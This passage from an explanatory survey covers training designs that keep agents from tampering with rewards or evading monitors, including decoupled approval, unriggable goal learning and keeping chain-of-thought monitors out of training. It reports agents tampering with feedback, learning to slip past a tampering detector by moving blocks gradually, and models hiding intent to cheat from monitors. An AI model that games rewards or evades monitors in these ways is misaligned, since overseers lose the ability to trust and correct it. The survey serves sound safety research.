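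They prove a limit on how many steps the agent can spend performing noticeably worse than the best cautious policy. The limit is inversely proportional to the smallest nonzero chance of seeing a reward. If that chance is 5%, the limit is twenty times as high as it would be at 100%.

In one test, the agent had to reach a treasure chest while avoiding a snake and several cells with a penalty that it never saw. It learned to avoid those cells even when the monitor showed other rewards only 5% of the time. An earlier method, Directed-E², kept visiting them. The new method did better than it on 43 of 48 further benchmarks and about as well on the other five. Kazemipour and colleagues note that Directed-E² would also eventually find the cautious policy if it started with pessimistic guesses, so some of the new method's advantage on invisible rewards comes from pessimism alone. Their method counts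 visits to each situation, so it works only when there are few enough situations to list.

### Guessing unseen rewards from similar cases

In larger worlds, an agent has to estimate the value of outcomes it hasn't observed from similar ones it has. In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025) trained a simulated robot to water plants in a room where it observed rewards only in the left half. A neural network learned to predict rewards using those observed in the left half, and the robot learned to water plants about equally well on both sides. Without these predictions, it would have had no way to learn whether plants on the right needed water.

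The same ability led to mistakes when the researchers put cacti in the right half. The robot lost a point each time it watered a cactus, but it never saw this penalty and watered cacti about as often as the other plants. The cacti looked different, but nothing in the robot's training had shown that the difference mattered.

To make the robot more cautious, Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500 reward predictors from different random starting points, then repeatedly drew ten and trained the robot to do well according to the most pessimistic one. Before this change, in a new room where the robot could learn about cacti on the left, it watered one unfamiliar kind of plant on the right about four times per episode, though this varied widely between runs. The cautious robot watered those plants about a fifth as often, and it watered ordinary plants more often than before. But it still didn't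 know whether the unfamiliar plants needed water, and if they had, it would have let them dry out.

All of these methods require the training program to have a record of the agent's actions, even when the reward is missing. The program can fill in −10 for a skipped repair only if the record shows that the agent skipped it. *Reinforcement Learning with Action-Triggered Observations*, by Ryabchenko and Mou, addresses a different problem, in which the current state can also be hidden and the agent's actions determine how likely it is to see that state. Such an agent plans a series of actions to carry out until its next observation. Hidden rewards still count toward its total, but working them out requires a belief about the state as well as about the reward.

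### Asking about an action the agent didn't take

The action under review can also make a supervisor's feedback unreliable. If an agent's action raises every score on the supervisor's form, ordinary training will make that action more likely. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, avoid this by asking the supervisor about a different action from the one the agent takes.

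At each step, the agent draws two independent samples from its policy. It carries out one, the action, and the supervisor judges the other, the query. The supervisor's approval reflects how good the query would be in the long run. Training uses the recorded approval to make the query more or less likely, but not to adjust the action.

Suppose an agent can either work or tamper, and currently does each half of the time. The supervisor's approval is 1 for working and 0 for tampering, but tampering adds 10 to whatever score comes next. Under ordinary training, working earns 1 and tampering earns 10. With separate draws, there are four equally likely cases:

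| Action taken | Query | True approval of the query | Recorded approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Work | 1 | 1 |
| Work | Tamper | 0 | 0 |
| Tamper | Work | 1 | 11 |
| Tamper | Tamper | 0 | 10 |

Queries about working average 6, and queries about tampering average 5. Tampering has raised both averages by 5, so working keeps its one-point lead, and training makes working more likely.

The general proof is short. Let g be the adjustment to the policy that makes a given query more likely. Since the corruption depends on the action and not on the query, the average update is

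average of (approval × g) + (average corruption) × (average of g)

The average of g over queries drawn from the policy is always zero, because making one choice more likely makes the others less likely. The second term therefore vanishes, and the average update is the same as it would be without corruption. Individual updates can still be far off, so large corruptions make learning noisier.

The same reasoning applies to an agent that lowers the ascertainment probability, q, which is the share of the supervisor's criticisms that reach the record. If q is the same for every query, all the average scores shrink by the same factor. The order of the queries stays the same as long as some criticism gets through, but learning slows down.

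### Testing decoupled approval

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The world stores the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the recorded feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
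|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken (Q-learning) | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval (Q-learning) | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken (policy gradient) | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval (policy gradient) | 6% | 13.7 |
| Training on rewards the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

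Q-learning estimates the value of each action, while policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly. With policy gradients, decoupling reduced tampering to the level of an agent that had no reason to tamper and presumably hit the blocks by accident.

Training on approval, even without decoupling, produced most of the improvement over ordinary training. Agents trained this way optimize only for the next judgment, so they don't take extra steps to create chances to tamper, but they did tamper when they came across the blocks on their way to the apples. Decoupling then reduced tampering by a further half to two-thirds.

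When a training monitor affects the reward, the agent can learn to evade it, as happened with the detector. The detector caught all the tampering by a separate agent that hadn't trained against it. The agent that did train against it learned to move the two blocks a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. Decoupled approval doesn't require the supervisor to recognize tampering, so it has no detector for the agent to evade.

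Decoupled approval cannot learn from results alone, so the supervisor has to judge the long-term effects of actions that nobody carries out. A factory owner, for example, would have to know how good skipping an inspection would be without seeing what followed. The experiment avoided this difficulty by taking its approval scores from a neural network already trained on the true rewards. It also used about 100 million steps, far more than people could judge.

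The proof also requires that tampering affect all queries equally. It fails for what Uesato and colleagues call "self-aggrandizing actions," which raise the score only for queries about themselves. For example, an agent might persuade the owner that skipping inspections is a good idea.

Suppose tampering adds 10 only to queries about tampering. If the agent tampers half of the time, those queries average 5, while queries about working average 1, so training favors tampering. If the agent tampers less than 10% of the time, working still scores higher. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the method can work when self-aggrandizing actions are rare enough, but they haven't proved it. The method's good results in their 3D world, which also broke the assumption of equal effects, offer some support for their suspicion.

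### Learning a goal without biasing it

An agent that learns its goal from people could also benefit from influencing what they tell it. Suppose a household robot has a switch that sets it to cook or tidy. Its owner will arrive in an hour and is equally likely to choose either. The robot can earn 10 points by cooking or 6 by tidying, so if it waits, it expects 8. If it sets the switch to cook before its owner arrives, it gets 10.

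Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, call a learning process *riggable* if the agent can shift the expected reward function in this way. In an *unriggable* process, the agent's choice of policy doesn't change the average of the possible reward functions, weighted by how likely the agent is to end up with each. For the robot, that average is half cooking and half tidying. The robot may still learn which job the owner wants, but it can't raise the probability of ending up with the cooking reward.

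A riggable process can lead the agent to do worse by every standard it might adopt. Suppose the robot loses one point by reaching the switch, whichever job it does. Setting the switch to cooking then earns 9, which is more than the 8 it expects from waiting. But a robot that was going to cook anyway would have earned 10 without touching the switch.

The unriggable condition still allows some manipulation. The robot could set the switch now by tossing a coin and gain an extra hour of work. Cooking and tidying would remain equally likely, but the result would no longer depend on what the owner wants. Armstrong and colleagues give a similar example in which a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess. Before the toss, the agent can reverse its goal so that it gets a reward when its opponent wins. It is still equally likely to want white or black to win, but it will choose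 the reversal because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

Armstrong and colleagues therefore prefer a stronger condition, *uninfluenceable*, which requires the right reward function to depend only on facts about the world that the agent can discover but not change. For example, a child who asks a parent for career advice learns a fact if both parents would give the same answer. If they might disagree, the answer may depend on which one the child asks. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and that the reverse holds on average if the agent considers a wide enough range of possible worlds.

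A developer can make a process uninfluenceable by having the robot pursue the goal its owner would have chosen if the robot had followed a fixed, harmless policy, such as waiting in a corner. The robot then gains nothing from touching the switch, but it has to predict the owner's choice correctly. Everitt and colleagues point out that the robot might also ignore a real instruction that the owner would not have given under the harmless policy. The robot can instead treat the owner's statements as evidence about a fixed goal. The developer then has to specify how those statements relate to what the owner wants, and the robot can't learn this from the statements alone.

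An uninfluenceable process can also create an incentive to seek information too aggressively. The robot still benefits from learning its goal sooner, and Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent might forcefully interrogate its user. A fixed goal also does not protect the measurements. If the maintenance agent correctly learns that the owner wants a short fault log, it still has a reason to skip inspections. Everitt and colleagues therefore treat influence over the goal and influence over the observations as separate problems that need different remedies.

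The published work on this condition is mostly mathematical. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate it with learning experiments in a small grid world, which is very different from training a language model on human feedback.

### Keeping a monitor out of training

These designs try to remove the benefit of bad behavior. A developer who can't do that can at least avoid rewarding an agent for hiding it. One way is to run a monitor during training but leave the reward unchanged when the monitor flags bad behavior. The agent then gains nothing by evading the monitor, so the monitor's verdicts remain more informative than if they affected the reward.

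OpenAI found that its reasoning models often stated their plans to cheat in their *chain of thought*, the text a model writes while working on a problem, and that another model could flag this. But training a model against these flags can teach it to hide its intent, as in the experiment by Baker and colleagues. OpenAI aims not to grade the chain of thought during reinforcement learning.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a monitoring system whose layers include probes of a model's internal activity, a model that reviews its behavior, and an agent that investigates. People can then intervene. OpenAI treats how to monitor models without encouraging them to evade monitoring as a problem in its own right.

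If the developer leaves rewards unchanged, training keeps reinforcing known misbehavior. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 attempts succeed by cheating and that the monitor flags 40 of them. With unchanged rewards, training reinforces all 50. If the developer withholds the reward from the flagged attempts, training reinforces only the 10 that the monitor missed. Withholding rewards therefore reduces cheating, but the cheating that remains is likely to become undetectable, whereas most of it would otherwise stay visible. Repairing the flawed tests or rewarding honest reports can reduce the cheating without penalizing what the monitor detects.

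A monitor can also influence the agent if the developer uses it to choose between versions. Suppose 60% of training runs produce an honest agent, 30% produce one that cheats openly and 10% produce one that hides its cheating. If the monitor flags only the open cheaters and the developer discards every flagged run, the share of agents that cheat falls from 40% to 14% (10 out of 70), but the monitor can't detect any of the remaining cheaters. Selecting agents this way applies much weaker pressure than adjusting an agent's reward thousands of times, but the monitor is no longer an independent check on the agent.

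Uesato and colleagues suggest using a tampering detector to decide whether to release a system. They warn that this can fail if the agent learns to evade the detector during training.

Keeping a monitor out of training also requires knowing everything that affects the reward. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded some models' chains of thought. It argued that this probably did little harm, partly because access to the text had no easily measured effect on the rewards. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* agrees with OpenAI's conclusions but gives a tentative 3% chance that the grading taught the models to leave concerning thoughts, such as power-seeking goals, out of their reasoning. OpenAI could then have missed evidence of misalignment.

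### What the developer has to know or control

| Design | What the developer must know or control | What can still benefit the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections chosen by a hidden draw | Control the draw, and keep it secret until the agent has finished its work | Making faults harder to see |
| Counting unseen outcomes | Know what the agent did, and either see each kind of reward sometimes or know how bad it could be | Falsifying visible rewards, or exploiting wrong guesses about unfamiliar cases |
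| Decoupled approval | Control the choice of query, and know how good an untaken action would be | Persuading the supervisor to approve of a particular bad action |
| Learning a goal the agent can't influence | Know how people's statements relate to what they want, or what they would have said under a harmless policy | Pressing people for information, or tampering with measurements of the outcome |
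| Keeping a monitor out of training | Control every use of its verdicts, including the choice between versions | Cheating itself, which remains rewarded |

A hidden draw requires the least knowledge, so it is a natural starting point for a developer who can keep the agent away from the inspections. Decoupled approval can work even when the agent can reach the feedback, but only if the supervisor already knows a lot about which actions are best. Some designs also work together. Uesato and colleagues, for example, recommend combining a tampering penalty with decoupled approval, so that the penalty discourages the tampering that the detector finds and decoupled approval keeps training from rewarding the tampering that the detector misses.
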